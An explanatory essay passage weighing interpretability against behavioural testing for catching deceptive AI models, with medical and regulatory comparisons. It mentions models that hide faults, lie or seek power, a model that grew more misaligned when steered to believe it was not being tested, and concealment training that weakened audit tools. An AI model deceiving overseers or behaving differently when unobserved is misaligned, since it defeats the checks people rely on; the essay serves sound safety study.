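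Researchers may find evidence of deception inside a model, but if they find none, they have to show that they didn't miss any. It is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. Networks also represent more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them (superposition), and the tools for separating these concepts leave errors, so part of the model always remains unexplained and could contain a fault.

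Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda concludes that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to reach that level for AI far more capable than people, unless there is a major breakthrough. Nanda is less confident about what large numbers of AI researchers could achieve.

A company could remove the part of the model that researchers don't understand, along with any fault hidden there, and release the rest if it works almost as well. But the reduced model would need new tests, and even the part researchers seem to understand could carry hidden information, for example in the exact strength of each feature.

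Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he describes a long-term aim of giving models a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He expected such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models before deployment. He mainly argues that a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence of whether it is deceptive, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find out.

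Amodei said that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he personally bet that a reliable scan would exist within 5 to 10 years. In December 2026, the company's monitors were still not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Even if the company meets its goal, detecting most problems would not show that a model has none.

In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If there were a billion, the features would cover about 3% of them. Suppose a fault involves one concept, equally likely to be any of the billion, and the inspection always recognises the fault if that concept is covered. If the inspection also has a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean result is only as much evidence against a fault that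 appears once in 1,000 tests as about 30 passed tests would be. Real faults may involve many concepts, which would make them easier to notice, and newer tools don't depend on a list of features. But nobody yet knows what share of a model's possible faults those tools cover.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), gives interpretability a role closer to the one Nanda proposes. Because nobody can be sure that training has worked, Amodei wants developers to pursue safety in several independent ways, including looking inside the model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) similarly says that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it, but also on careful training and on developers' willingness to hold a model back.

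*The Adolescence of Technology* also argues that interpretability could in principle show what a model would do in situations that nobody can test. Amodei compares this to opening a watch that keeps good time and finding a worn part that will soon break. Such predictions would be the most valuable use of interpretability for validation, but many current tools can't make them directly. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders read the activations produced when someone runs the model on an input, so they describe situations that somebody has already tried.

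Activations recorded during a test may also differ from those in real use. Amodei reports that a model became more misaligned when Anthropic's researchers steered it so that it no longer believed it was being tested. Steering thus revealed misalignment that the ordinary tests had missed.

### How much does an imperfect check add?

Nanda and Amodei agree that a check can be useful without being reliable enough to use alone. Nanda calls interpretability a possible source of "de-correlated signal", meaning that it might catch problems that other methods miss. How much it adds depends on how often it does so:

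$$\Pr[\text{both miss}]=\Pr[\text{tests miss}]\times\Pr[\text{inspection misses}\mid\text{tests miss}]$$

Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models, and an inspection catches half of those. The tests and inspection together miss 10%, so the inspection has halved the risk. If the inspection catches only a tenth of the models that the tests miss, the two together miss 18%.

The company could use the improvement to save money instead. If it cuts its tests until they miss 40% of deceptive models, and the inspection still catches half of those, it would miss 20% overall, the same as before it added the inspection. But if the inspection catches only a tenth of the missed models, the company would miss 36%, far more than with the full set of tests alone. If the inspection turns out to be useless, a developer that kept all its tests loses only what it spent on the inspection. Dropping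 tests adds the risk of missing more deceptive models.

To know whether a clean inspection can justify fewer tests, researchers would need to measure how often inspection catches flawed models that have already passed good behavioural tests, not just its overall success rate on planted flaws. The evidence from *AuditBench* is not encouraging, since stronger concealment training made both black-box and interpretability tools less useful.

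### Explanations and outcomes in medicine

Doctors and philosophers have similarly argued about whether people need to understand a medical model or only know that it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…*, Rudin (2019) argues that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its users may not know when. Rudin recommends models that people can read directly, and argues that these are often about as accurate as black boxes when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure.

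In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) replies that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it works. London argues that theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so careful evidence that a treatment works should count for more than a theory of how it works.

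Heart medicine provides an example of the danger. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these were associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in a large trial, patients who took them were more likely to die than those who took a placebo.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also compare black-box models to drugs such as paracetamol. They argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor or patient that a particular decision is right, and they recommend thorough validation in varied groups of patients. They still consider explanations useful to developers looking for faults.

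The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than most AI tests meet. In a drug trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, so the trial measures the effect of using it. A test on old hospital records measures only whether a model's predictions match what happened. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test, even though using it to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma. A randomised trial might have revealed the danger, but only by exposing patients to it, whereas a doctor could see the problem in the readable model before anyone used it.

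Rudin's solution is not available for chatbots, because nobody knows how to build a readable model with similar abilities. London's solution is harder to apply to chatbots than to drugs. A drug remains the same molecule after its trial and has a limited set of approved uses, whereas developers change chatbots often and users can ask them anything.

### What regulators accept

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that governments should not yet require companies to inspect models' internals, because it was unclear what a law could require. He suggested requiring companies to disclose how they test models before release, including any use of interpretability. Existing AI rules mostly treat understanding a model as a requirement in addition to testing it.

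The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against measures chosen in advance. The systems must also be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and people must be able to oversee them. The Act does not reduce the testing required for a well-understood system. For the most powerful general-purpose models, it requires evaluations that include adversarial testing.

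The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning takes a similar approach. It asks applicants for evidence about their data, training and test results, and for explanations suited to the people who develop, operate or investigate the system. The agency accepts that applicants may be unable to explain the system's inner workings well enough, and in that case it expects further protection, such as a separate system that monitors the outputs. Under aviation's coverage rules for ordinary software, developers also use knowledge of a program's internals to identify missing tests, so greater access to the internals can lead to more testing.

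Bank regulators come closer to accepting a trade-off between inspection and testing. SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk that American regulators issued in 2011, asked banks to assess whether a model's design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. It said that a bank unable to see the inner workings of a model it had bought might have to rely more on other evidence, such as how the outputs changed with the inputs. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority went further in its 2023 statement on model risk, SS1/23. Under that statement, banks sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and validate those in higher tiers more intensively. In judging complexity, they may consider how easy a machine-learning model is to interpret. A model that is easier to interpret could therefore be placed in a lower tier and validated less intensively, although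 the statement does not say how many tests this would save.

In its 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to validate performance, including for different patient groups, on data they did not use in development. The guidance doesn't offer a shorter set of tests for models whose inner workings people understand. The agency lets manufacturers make some planned changes to a device without a new application, but only if they follow a test plan it has already approved.

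American law makes a much larger concession for some software that advises clinicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software does not count as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. Qualifying software needs no agency review before release, so an understandable basis can remove a testing requirement altogether.

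The exemption leaves clinicians to catch the software's mistakes, but explanations did not reliably help them do so in the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed.
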